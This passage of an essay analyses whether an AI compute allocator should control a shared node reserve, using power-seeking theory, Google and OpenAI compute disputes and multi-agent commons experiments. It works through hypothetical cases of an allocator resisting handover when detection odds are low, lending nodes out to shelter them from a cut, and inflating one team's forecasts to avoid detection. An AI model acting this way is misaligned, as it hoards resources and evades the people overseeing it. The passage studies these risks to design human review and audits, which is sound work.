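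Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops some of these assumptions. He considers an agent that maximises expected value and whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. The agent gains power when it can choose from a wider range of gambles over outcomes. If a new position offers every gamble the old one did and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the range widens in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it. He suggests that money, energy and compute might widen the range this way, although he grants that treating them as useful for any goal takes "quite a bit of idealization".

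Such an agent would also take risks to gain or keep a stronger position, and it would take bigger risks for a larger stock. Suppose that handing over the reserve is worth 0.5 to an allocator, keeping it is worth 0.8, and getting caught resisting is worth nothing. Resisting is then the better choice as long as the chance of getting caught is below 37.5%. If the stock were a small margin and keeping it were worth only 0.55, that threshold would fall to about 9%. An audit that catches one case in five would therefore deter the allocator from keeping the margin but not the pool.

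Sienicki and Sienicki reduce the argument to a single inequality. Let $\Pi_1$ be the courses of action open to an agent, and $\Pi_2$ a larger set that includes all of them. If the old options stay available and keep their value, then

$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_2} V(\pi)\;\ge\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_1}V(\pi)$$

The best result the agent can reach with more options is at least as good as the best it could reach before. It may be no better, though, and a trained system may not use the extra options well. This comparison also leaves out the time it takes to get resources and the response that getting them may provoke from other people. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that resources help with some goals in some environments, but that capability alone does not establish a universal tendency to accumulate them.

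### From useful to pursued

Thorstad's main objection is that a thing can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An allocator might have similar commitments. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, concedes a related point to another critic, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. If an argument shows the direction of a motive but not its strength, it establishes that an agent has an incentive but does not predict what the agent will do.

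Thorstad also objects to counting outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Similarly, handing over the reserve might let the allocator choose among ten harmless closing tasks. Ten of the fourteen outcomes would then follow from handing over, and 71% of random goals would favour it. If defenders of the theorems accept this, designers can easily fix the problem by adding such tasks. If they answer that a sensible agent would see the ten tasks as much the same, then counting outcomes was never a good guide to behaviour. This is a strong objection to reading the 80% figure as a forecast, but it doesn't refute the ordinary observation that spare compute is useful.

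Engineers train and instruct real allocators to serve teams, so their goals aren't random either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for bad power-seeking. The rating that penalized an empty pool is a small example of that difficulty, and a reasonable manager might well have chosen it.

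Much of Thorstad's paper is about whether AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, but an AI could undermine a reserve by seeking far less. Lending out 40 nodes to shelter them from a cut breaks no explicit rule and does no obvious harm, so an AI with scruples against robbing a bank might still do it. Thorstad's argument that an AI won't necessarily pursue power just because power is useful to it still applies in full to the allocator, and only observation of real systems can show how often they act on such an incentive.

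Tarsney adds that we often cannot rank two positions by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose four projects want the pool. In one position, the allocator can veto a project, and the nodes then go to one of the other three at random. In the other, it can favour a project, which then gets the nodes half the time, while each of the others gets them one time in six. An allocator that only wants to keep the nodes from one project always succeeds with the veto, but succeeds five times in six by favouring another project. An allocator that only wants one particular project to get the nodes succeeds a third of the time with the veto and half the time by favouring that project. Which position is more powerful depends on the goal, so we cannot use the theory to predict which one an allocator with unknown goals would try to obtain.

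Tarsney thinks the theory is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. In a world of many rivals, where seeking power is costly, it may predict very little. He has the whole world in mind, but the same distinction applies inside an organisation. A team's agent with 40 spare nodes cannot command its fifteen neighbours, whereas an allocator that can reassign 1,760 nodes comes close to deciding what every team can do. If he is right, restricting the allocator to the reserve both limits the damage of a failure and weakens the reason to expect one.

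### Keeping the stocks apart

Organisations can get some of the savings of pooling while keeping separate stocks. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's research magazine, describes research on companies that leave stock in separate locations but share information about it. It concludes that decentralisation is now a viable alternative to centralisation, even before counting the advantage of spreading risk. This approach should be cheaper still for compute than for goods, since nobody has to ship the hardware.

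In principle, the sixteen teams could hold 10 spare nodes each, 160 in all, and lend them whenever another team ran short. If every team always lent what it was not using, they would have the same protection as a pool, and the largest single stock would be 10 nodes. With 640 nodes they could tolerate many refusals to lend. The right amount lies somewhere between 160 and 640, depending on how willing the teams are to lend.

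If a program can order the loans and the teams' agents must obey, it controls the same nodes that a central allocator would, and an intruder who takes over the program can empty all sixteen stores. Keeping the stores separate protects their owners only if each team can refuse a loan, but then each team can also hoard.

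## The case for pooling with people in charge of release

The power to refuse a transfer could go to a person who works for the whole organisation instead of to the teams. The organisation would keep its 160 spare nodes in one pool, an AI would forecast demand and propose transfers, and that person would have to approve any large transfer before it happened.

Supporters of this arrangement treat the size of a reserve and the authority over it as separate choices. The square-root rule gives a pool of 160 nodes regardless of who approves their release, so an organisation can save 480 nodes without letting an AI release the remaining 160.

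### What the AI keeps and what it loses

| Power | The AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing demand | Reads every team's use and queue | Read the same records without going through the AI |
| Proposing | Names a team, an amount and a period | Can change a proposal or make their own |
| Releasing | Makes small loans, up to a fixed total | Approve everything else |
| Refilling | Takes nodes back when a loan's term ends | Decide on purchases and early recalls |
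| Auditing | Has no part in it | Compare the transfers with the rules |

People decide on purchases because buying capacity for the pool releases money from the cash reserve. They also decide on early recalls, which take nodes from a team in the middle of its work. The AI has no part in auditing because it would be checking its own proposals.

This division would help against all three failures described earlier. When the intruder registers a seventeenth team on a Friday evening, the request for 120 nodes goes to a person, who only has to notice that no such team exists. When the allocator puts fifteen small requests ahead of an urgent repair, the person can reverse the order if the screen also shows the requests the allocator left out. When the allocator lends 40 nodes for six months just before a planned cut, the person can shorten the loan if the screen shows its length.

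How much this protects the pool depends on how many bad proposals the person catches. Suppose the allocator again has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. Let $q$ be the chance that the person catches the resulting bad proposal, and $p$ the chance that the person fails independently, for example by taking a bribe or losing a password. The chance of losing the pool is then

$$P = p + (1-p)\times 0.05 \times (1-q)$$

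If $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 80%, the chance of losing the pool is about 2% a year, and the expected loss falls from 8 nodes to about 3. A person who approves everything raises the chance to about 6%, because an intruder can reach the nodes through either the allocator or the person. At these figures, the person must catch more than about one in five bad proposals for the arrangement to be safer than the AI alone. Even a perfect reviewer would leave a 1% chance of losing the pool, slightly more than the 0.7% chance of losing as many nodes from sixteen independent margins. Several reviewers in sequence, or several key holders who must act together, might lower the 1%.

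Review also takes time. If approval takes two days, a team that asks for 15 nodes for a week loses 29% of the node time it requested. In the LinkedIn pool that Goyal and colleagues describe, requests arrived every 16 seconds on average during the sampled peak, and nobody can review loans at that rate. People would have to approve larger blocks, such as 30 nodes for one team for a week, and let ordinary software hand out the nodes within each block.

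The sixteen teams would produce a manageable number of such decisions. Suppose every team keeps its basic 100 nodes and the pool holds about 230, so the allocator never touches a working node. In an average week, eight teams go over 100, by about 16 nodes each. If the AI may grant loans of up to 20 nodes by itself, it handles five or six of these requests and a person handles two or three. The small loans add up to about 50 nodes in an average week, so the owners could cap their total at 80 and reach the cap in fewer than one week in ten. A failed allocator could then take up to 80 nodes without a person's approval, which is twice one team's margin in the original arrangement but about a third of the pool.

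### Google's chips

This argument assumes that people release a shared reserve sensibly, and Google's experience is a long test of that assumption. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, describes how Google's AI researchers got computing power before and after the company merged its two AI labs.

At Google Brain, researchers chose their own projects with little supervision. Each received credits to spend on chips in an internal market where the price moved with demand, according to Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, who both worked at Google. Goldie says some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. The chips were therefore a shared stock, and hundreds of individuals kept the right to draw on it. The price rationed the chips, so no manager had to judge whose work mattered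 more. But such a market favours whoever has credits to spend, even if the company needs another project more.

In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, a London lab with a more top-down structure. Dai says Google still has a pool for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company is training a large model. The 2024 training run paused some research for about a quarter, and some researchers gave up their projects altogether. If a pool empties whenever the company's main project needs more, it serves only as a reserve for that project.

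Dai says the remaining researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because such work makes more sense to the leadership. He noticed that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game, concluded he would never get the compute to work on the problem, and left to start a company. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini at DeepMind, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. He also left to found a company, in 2024.

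These witnesses have all left Google, and most now run companies that compete with it for researchers and investors. The merger also came just after ChatGPT, when models were growing and every lab was running short of chips, so nobody can say how much of the shortage came from the new way of deciding. Google told Bloomberg that a "rigorous, ongoing process" sends compute to its most important priorities. Concentration may also have worked for a time. *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Tencent News, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis considered Gemini 3 Pro the strongest model in the world when it was released in November 2025.

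Noam Shazeer's case shows that seniority doesn't protect a team's allocation. He helped lead the development of Gemini after his return to Google in 2024, yet less than two years later he had to tell one of his teams about a cut to its compute, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. The Wall Street Journal's account, carried by Hindustan Times, doesn't establish that he left because of the cut. An earlier Hindustan Times story, *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*, reports that former employees describe having to navigate internal politics to get compute.

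Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important, according to the people who spoke to the Journal. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, has complained that long-term research gets too little compute. Brin is one of the company's owners, so his interventions aren't capture in the sense used here. But an organisation that puts one person in charge of releasing nodes should expect someone more powerful to sometimes release them instead, and its audit should record those transfers too.

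People outside Google can't tell which side is winning the argument over chips. According to 博阳, SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that Google's cloud business had won a fight with Gemini over compute quotas. In October Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that DeepMind's frontier research had first claim on capacity, even though this could limit cloud sales in the short term, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Both may be partly right, since the largest training runs could have first claim while everything else is short of compute. Outsiders could settle the question if Google published how much compute each side requested and received.

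A newer, smaller example is a GPU cluster that Y Combinator, an investment firm, opened in July and reserved for its startups. Hindustan Times reports that the firm was responding to a case last year in which one of its startups needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. People manage this central reserve, and it exists because each company alone was too small to get what it needed. It is too new to show whether its managers will favour some startups over others.

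### OpenAI's 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). In effect, it set aside part of a shared stock of compute for one purpose and left executives in charge of releasing it.

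*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing about six people, that the team never got close to that share. The team received far less through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for needs that came up between budget meetings, which is what a central reserve is for. Senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions.

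The team published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about the cause, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said access had been a problem from the start. Several agreed that once Sutskever was gone, nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments about compute. If so, the team's share depended more on who asked for it than on what the company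 had promised.

The promise was also hard to enforce because nobody had defined it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the compute in the last year. If the team got 2% in its first year, its score (the compute it received divided by the compute it was due) would be 0.1 under the first reading, 0.4 under the second, and at least 1 under the third, which would put OpenAI on schedule.

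It was also unclear who was entitled to the compute. The announcement opened by presenting the team and the 20% together, which suggests the compute was for the team, but further down it called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and said the company expected many teams to contribute. In 2024, after the team had gone, the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* asked whether the company would still dedicate 20% to safety research and, if not, what share it was giving. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise. Altman then posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work "across the entire company", NDTV reported. This wording changed which teams could count towards the share and no longer tied the 20% to compute secured by July 2023. No one outside the company can check the figure if both "compute" and "safety" can change meaning.

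An AI allocator without the power to release could not have forced OpenAI to deliver what it had promised. It could have reported every week what the team was due and what it had received, but a spreadsheet could have done the same once somebody had settled the definitions. When named people are in charge of release, each refusal can be traced to a person and a date. That makes broken promises easier to prove, which may discourage some of them.

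### Why human holders fail

Economists have studied the same problem in companies that move money between divisions. They call this arrangement an internal capital market, with headquarters as the allocator and the company's cash as the reserve.

In his 1986 paper on free cash flow, Michael Jensen argued that managers with more cash than their profitable projects need tend to spend it on unprofitable growth when they should return it to shareholders. They do so because a larger company brings them more power and often more pay. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) cite the paper on the misallocation of funds. Unlike Niskanen's officials, who want a large stock for its own sake, Jensen's managers may waste theirs. A reserve manager like this would release nodes for mediocre work in quiet weeks and have none left when a team badly needed them. Jensen thought debt could restrain managers, since interest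 payments use up the spare cash. A compute reserve could have a similar restraint, such as a rule that the organisation must sell or return any nodes above the agreed size at the end of each quarter.

People who hold a reserve can also act to protect it. Fulghieri and Hodrick model a division manager who acts to make the company less likely to sell her division, because she would personally lose from a sale. The allocator that lent out 40 nodes before a cut did much the same thing.

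Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, points out that headquarters, unlike a bank, controls the projects it funds and can move money between them. He calls this winner-picking and shows that it can create value even if the company cannot raise any more money. Suppose four projects share 40 nodes, and each node produces three units of value in the best project and one unit in the others. An even split produces 60 units, and putting all 40 nodes into the best project produces 120. Picking one project at random would average 60, so a manager who picks the best one more than a quarter of the time beats the even split on average, though with a greater risk of a poor result.

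Stein's model also implies that headquarters may do better with a small and focused set of projects, because similar projects are easier to rank. A manager who overrates every customer-service job by 30% still ranks those jobs correctly against each other, but may rank them wrongly against a research project. Some of the complaints at Google fit this pattern, because its managers have to compare paying cloud customers, the next Gemini and research that may take years to produce a return. The sixteen teams might do better with a few reviewers who each know one kind of work than with one reviewer for everything.

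Selfish managers don't necessarily allocate badly. A chief executive who only wants a bigger company still gains by putting money where it grows fastest. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Scharfstein and Stein (2000) explain bad allocation by adding lobbying by division managers, whom the chief executive has to keep happy. The manager of a weak division gives up less by lobbying, since her work there produces little. Suppose a month of ordinary work is worth 10 to a strong manager and 3 to a weak one, and a month of lobbying is worth 4 to either. Only the weak manager lobbies. The chief executive is herself an employee of the shareholders, and she finds it easier to reward the lobbyist with a bigger investment budget than with cash. This leads to a kind of "socialism" in which strong divisions subsidise weak ones.

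Compute can be a currency of this kind. The Los Angeles Times reports that when Goldie was planning to leave Google for a startup, the company offered her more computing power to stay, but she left anyway. Tom McGrath, another former researcher, describes a "carrot of compute" for people who join the big training run and no chips for those who don't. Such offers may serve the company, since losing a good researcher is expensive. But when a manager hands out nodes to keep people happy, the nodes no longer go where they add the most value.

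*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) examined how 165 diversified conglomerates, companies with divisions in unrelated industries, were investing in 1979. Divisions in industries with good prospects tended to invest less than independent firms in the same industry, and those in industries with poor prospects tended to invest more. The pattern was stronger where managers owned little of the company's stock, which points to a conflict between headquarters and investors. By 1994, 53 of the companies were still independent diversified conglomerates, 55 had sold unrelated divisions to focus on one business, and 57 had been bought or, in two cases, liquidated. Those that refocused came to invest more like independent firms in their industries.

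The survival figures are weak evidence, because many companies changed hands in those years for reasons unrelated to how they divided their budgets. The change in investment among the companies that refocused is stronger evidence, although they chose to refocus and may already have differed from the rest. Ownership matters for the sixteen teams too, because someone who controls a reserve but has no stake in the results has less reason to resist lobbying. The organisation should probably reward its reviewers according to the results that teams get from the released nodes.

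Fair decisions can also do harm. In *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, Brusco and Panunzi (2005) try to explain why diversified companies often sell for less than focused ones. Earlier researchers blamed lobbying and power struggles. In Brusco and Panunzi's model, headquarters always moves money to its best use, but managers value the funds they control and work less hard if they expect to lose them. The lost effort can outweigh the gain from better allocation.

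These models and studies concern money in large companies, and none involves an AI that proposes the transfers. An AI's proposals could make lobbying harder if the organisation records them. A reviewer who gives nodes to a persistent team leader against the AI's ranking would have to write down a reason, and an auditor could later check whether it was sound. Team leaders would then have an incentive to lobby the AI too, by filling its records with optimistic estimates.

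### Whose forecast does the reviewer see?

A reviewer who relies on the AI for information may control release in name only. Suppose the AI forecasts that one team will need 130 nodes next week and proposes a loan of 30. If the reviewer has no other figure, she can only accept the forecast or guess. The AI also chooses which transfers to propose, and she can't easily approve one that nobody has proposed.

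Her incentives make this worse. People will blame her if she refuses a loan that the AI recommended and the team misses a deadline, but if she approves one that turns out to be unnecessary, she can point to the forecast. She may well approve nearly everything, in which case the AI would in effect control release while she took responsibility for it. This is the strongest objection to leaving release with people, because the records would look the same as they would under careful review.

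Supporters reply that she can have a real choice if she has demand data that does not come from the AI. The AI must not be able to edit the system that measures each team's use. Teams should send their requests to her and the AI at the same time, so that she sees the ones it leaves out. She also needs a simple forecast of her own, such as each team's average use over the past eight weeks. These records would be much less useful if another copy of the same AI model summarised them for her, since both copies might make the same mistake.

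Such data would expose large distortions sooner than small ones. Suppose the AI overstates one team's need by 10 nodes every week. That need varies by about 20 nodes from week to week, so after $n$ weeks the average gap between forecast and use has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{n}$. Ten nodes is twice the standard error only after 16 weeks. A 40-node overstatement for one team would reach the same threshold in one week. So would a 10-node overstatement for each of the sixteen teams, because it adds 160 nodes to a total that varies by only 80. A small, steady favour to one team is therefore the hardest distortion to detect.

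Even this comparison can mislead. A team that receives 10 extra nodes will probably find something to run on them, and its recorded use will then match the inflated forecast. The reviewer would need to see how much work was waiting before she released the nodes, and how urgent it was. Past use also doesn't show plans such as next week's product launch, so she has to hear about them from the people running them, whose forecasts can be wrong too. Hindustan Times reports that some startups predicted surges in demand that never came and had to resell the computing capacity they had bought.

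Before looking at the AI's proposal, she can also write down how much she would release. With two or three large requests a week, she has time to do this. When the two figures differ, she has a specific question to ask. If they match for months, the owners may reasonably wonder whether she is doing the exercise.

The owners can test her by slipping bad proposals in among the real ones, such as a loan to a team that does not exist. If she catches 16 of 20, her true catch rate is probably between 58% and 92%, far above the 20% at which review starts to make the pool safer. If she catches only three, her true rate could be as low as 5%, and she may be adding more risk than she removes.

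## Whether the total stock falls once teams respond

Whoever approves the releases, pooling is worthwhile only if the organisation ends up holding fewer spare nodes in total. The calculated saving of 480 nodes assumed that the teams' needs were independent and that every team gave up its margin the day the pool opened. In practice, teams may all be busy in the same week, and they may keep some nodes back in case the pool can't meet their needs. Supporters of pooling expect both effects to be small, while opponents expect them to cancel most of the saving.

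### Busy weeks that coincide

Let $r$ be the correlation between any two teams' weekly needs. It is 0 if the needs are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. A pool that gives the same protection as the separate margins must then hold

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = z\sigma\sqrt{n\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)}$$

With $r = 0$, the pool must hold 160 nodes, as before. With $r = 0.3$, the standard deviation of the total need rises from 80 nodes to about 188, and the pool must hold about 375. With $r = 1$, it must hold 640, as many as the separate margins combined, so pooling saves nothing.

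Sixteen teams form 120 pairs, so a correlation of just 0.1 between them raises the pool from 160 nodes to 253. Adding more teams doesn't help much when they are correlated. A hundred teams could cut their reserves by 90% if they were independent, but only by about 45% at a correlation of 0.3, compared with 41% for sixteen teams.

Office hours are one source of correlation. On the university cluster that Wang and colleagues profiled, people submitted most of their jobs between 10 a.m. and noon and between 2 and 6 p.m., and far fewer at night. The groups' needs are therefore correlated by the hour, but a weekly average smooths this out. Weekly needs move together for other reasons, such as a product launch or the release of a new model that every team wants to test. AI-run teams needn't keep office hours, which should spread their work more evenly over the day. But sixteen teams that run on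 the same model might react to the same event in the same way at the same time. An organisation should estimate $r$ from its own usage records before it settles on a pool of 160.

### Margins that survive the pool

Suppose the teams distrust the pool and each keeps half its margin. Together they hold 320 spare nodes, and the 160 in the pool bring the total to 480, which is still 160 fewer than before pooling. If they keep all their margins, the total rises to 800. When the teams' needs are correlated, the pool has to be larger, so pooling starts to add to the total even if the teams keep a smaller share of their margins.

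| Correlation between teams | Pool needed | Total if teams keep half their margins | Total if teams keep all | Most each team can keep before the total passes 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 480 | 800 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 253 | 573 | 893 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 375 | 695 | 1,015 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 466 | 786 | 1,106 | 11 |
| 1 | 640 | 960 | 1,280 | 0 |

If the correlation is 0.3 and teams keep half their margins, the organisation has 55 more spare nodes than it had without a pool.

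Hidden margins cost the owners more than declared ones. If the teams' needs are independent and each team openly keeps 20 nodes, the pool only has to cover needs above 120, which takes roughly 80 nodes and brings the total to about 400. If the teams keep the same 20 nodes secretly, the owners build a pool of 160 and pay for 80 extra nodes that add little. The owners would probably do better to allow a small declared margin than to forbid margins and have teams hide them.

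Teams may also have to keep part of their margin because no pool can deliver capacity fast enough. In *CPU-Limits kill Performance* (2025), services that have to answer requests quickly needed to reserve 25–45% more processor capacity than they used on average to keep their slowest responses within target. In *Reconciling Strict SLOs with Low Cost under Fine-Grained Load Fluctuations* (2026), a test service needed 11 running copies for its average load and 16 for its peak. LinkedIn's pool returns borrowed GPUs in about 30 seconds, which is far too slow for a surge that lasts a second. If 10 of each team's 40 spare nodes absorb such surges, 160 nodes must stay with the teams however well the pool works.

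Teams have more reason to keep nodes when replacements are slow to arrive. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers*, relaying The Information's August 2026 story *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch*, reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) told its engineers in May to waste less processor capacity so that it could serve its customers. Engineers who used to get a server within hours said they were waiting days. Longport's *New Trend in Agentic AI*, an item in an investor news feed, adds that AWS has given teams deadlines for reducing their use, and that engineers are shutting down idle development servers so that AWS can rent out the capacity.

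Amazon disputes that anything has changed. It told The Information that it still meets the "overwhelming majority" of its internal and external needs and has always worked with its teams on efficiency. The engineers are unnamed, so it is hard to know how widespread the delays are.

If their account is right, the campaign removed idle servers but also gave engineers a reason to hold on to the next ones. Engineers don't need to keep an idle server if they can replace it the same afternoon. Suppose a team's need drifts at random, so that the uncertainty about it grows with the square root of time. If the wait for new servers goes from six hours to four days, it is 16 times as long, and the team needs four times as much spare capacity to cover it.

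As a rule of thumb, AWS advises customers to move to a smaller machine if they use less than 40% of a server's processor and memory capacity over four weeks. Applied across a team's servers, that rule would let a team that needs 100 nodes on average hold 250, so it would catch forgotten servers but very little deliberate hoarding.

### Letting software size each margin

An organisation can also shrink its margins without a pool, by no longer letting teams set them. Google's Autopilot did this by having software set the limits, and the 2020 study of it is still one of the most detailed accounts of how margins change as a result.

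Rzadca and colleagues found that memory slack halved, from 46% to 23%, in a sample of 20,000 jobs. The 46% is for jobs whose limits Google enforced loosely. Average slack was 60% where Google killed tasks as soon as they exceeded their limits. The tenfold cut in serious memory failures comes from the same sample. In one month, such failures disrupted manually managed jobs on 807 to 994 job-days per 5,000 jobs, compared with 98 under the better of Autopilot's two methods.

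Teams mostly chose whether to use Autopilot, so jobs that used it may have differed from the others to begin with. To check, the researchers followed 500 jobs that switched to it in the same month. Their average slack fell from 75% to 20% and stayed there through the second month. Wasted memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, and the number of job-days with a memory failure fell from 348 to 48. There was no control group, but ordinary drift is unlikely to explain a change that large.

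But Autopilot sized each job separately and held no central stock, so the results don't show whether teams would give up their margins in exchange for a claim on a shared reserve.

The results may weaken the case for a pool. Rzadca and colleagues measured slack against the 95th percentile of use, which for one of the sixteen teams is about 133 nodes. A team that holds 140 has 5% slack by Google's measure. Real teams that set their own limits probably start with much more padding. If so, some of the saving that a real organisation credits to its new pool would come from trimming that padding, which it could have done without creating a stock worth capturing.

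Google also had to persuade its engineers to use Autopilot. Its dashboard showed every job's owner the limits Autopilot would have chosen, even for jobs that didn't use it. Google then made Autopilot the default for small jobs and new ones, gave people notice and let them opt out, and met almost no resistance. Teams with special needs could plug in their own forecasting programs, and within three months those programs were managing 13% of Google's computing resources. Jobs under Autopilot came to account for over 48% of the resources Google used. A central reserve could copy this approach by publishing for a few months what it would have lent to each team, before it asks anyone to give up a node.

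Later work has extended automatic sizing, but still one service at a time. *Slant* (2026) changes how requests are spread over the copies of a service, which lets the sizing software follow the load more closely. Over a 24-hour record of production traffic, it used 22% fewer processor cores than one established method. Compared with sending requests to each copy in turn, it used 28% fewer cores and spent 60% fewer minutes outside its performance target. Some slack seems hard to remove this way. *Optimal Configuration of API Resources in Cloud Native Computing* (2025) points out that software that adds copies when either processor or memory runs low will leave the other underused.

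Where people still set their own requests, little seems to have changed since 2020. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) describes a research institute whose users add large safety margins because a job that runs out of memory may fail. Fewer than half the jobs used at least 50% of what they had requested. The institute has started showing users what their earlier jobs used so that they can request less.

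### Lending without shrinking

Wang and colleagues came closer to a central reserve. After finding that average compute use on their university's 219 GPUs was 19.8%, they built DeepShare, a scheduler that lends out any quota a group isn't using. The borrowed GPUs go to jobs that users have marked as interruptible, and the scheduler stops those jobs when the quota's owner needs the GPUs back.

The researchers replayed 3,200 of the cluster's own jobs through a simulation of DeepShare. The average wait fell from the recorded figure of about 74 minutes to about 19. Groups had been getting on average 75% of what they were entitled to at any moment, and in the simulation they got all of it. On a much smaller real cluster of 16 GPUs, a batch of 50 jobs finished 24% sooner with lending alone, and the average wait fell by 37%.

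*ModelLess* (2026) reports a larger effect from a similar idea. In a four-hour test, researchers lent the GPUs of a lightly used online service to a second job whenever the service didn't need them. The GPUs spent 51.5% of the time computing, compared with 1.0% for the service alone. The comparison favors lending because the service had eight GPUs to itself and used only four, but the researchers say that real services they have observed are similar.

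Lending makes use of idle GPUs, but the organisation still owns just as many. The organisation saves money only if it later buys fewer than it otherwise would have, and none of these tests ran long enough to show whether it did.

The simulation also can't show how groups would respond, because it replays jobs that people submitted under the old rules. Under the new rules, a group that wants to keep others from using its quota could mark every job as guaranteed, or submit a job that occupies GPUs and does nothing. DeepShare's fairness score wouldn't detect this, because it counts the GPUs a group has received, whether or not the group is using them. The scheduler could also measure use, but a determined group could then run pointless jobs to keep the chips busy.

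### Agents that share a stock with no allocator

People ran the teams in all these systems. In two experiments from 2026, AI agents shared a stock that nobody was in charge of.

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same language model managed electricity for four imaginary users with a shared reserve. Each agent had 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare in the daytime and needed 10 at night. It could store the surplus in its own battery or give it to the reserve. At night it could switch off some of its demand and draw on the reserve for whatever its battery didn't cover. The instructions told each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use of the reserve could leave less for everyone later, but did not ask the agents to cooperate. The agents could not talk to each other or see that the game would last 24 rounds.

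The reserve refilled itself a little like a fish population, by an amount

$$gS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where $S$ is the energy in the reserve, $K$ is its capacity and $g$ sets the speed of growth. The refill is largest, at $gK/4$, when the reserve is half full, and it is zero when the reserve is empty. The researchers changed $g$ and left everything else alone, so that the four agents together needed 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the largest possible refill.

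When the agents needed no more than the largest refill, the reserve stayed at least half full in almost every run. When they needed 10% more than the largest refill, all three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) let it fall. At 20% more, the reserve was effectively empty in 29 out of 30 runs, on average somewhere between round 14 and round 20. The agents then had to buy power from the grid, and more than 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the game.

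The agents could have avoided this with a small cut in use. In the 20% case, the four agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round and the reserve could supply 9.17, so each had to give up less than half a kilowatt-hour of the 10 it used every night. The researchers calculated that perfectly selfish players would preserve the reserve for their own sake if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The agents' results looked more like those of players who valued each round at 90–92%. Bad planning or a poor grasp of how the reserve refilled could have produced the same pattern, so the experiment can't show whether the agents were impatient. Telling the models to reason for longer helped Gemini a great deal and made no significant difference to the other two.

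A pool of compute nodes can't collapse in this way, because each node comes back when its loan ends, however many the teams borrowed last week. A cash reserve is a closer match, since money that one team spends is gone when another needs it, though cash doesn't reproduce either. The way the agents behaved when the resource was running short may still carry over. They took what they needed until nothing was left, even though each of them would have been better off making a small sacrifice. Pooling saves nodes by keeping the reserve as small as the agreed risk allows, so it leaves the teams closer to running short than 640 spare nodes would.

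One remedy is to let the agents make rules, which Rehm (2026) tried in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* using a simulated fishery called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents fished from one lake for up to 12 rounds, and any agent that couldn't cover its need of seven fish a round dropped out permanently. After each catch, the agents could discuss the situation and propose laws, written as short computer programs. The software tested each law, the agents voted on it, and laws that won a majority applied in every later round. Rehm ran eight models from four companies five times each, so every percentage below comes from 40 runs.

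| Condition | No self-made rules | Self-made rules |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty: the lake can yield 50 fish a round, and the agents need 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight: the yield falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal: the yield falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The percentages are the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving. Rules seem to have helped when fish were plentiful, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, rules made almost no difference.

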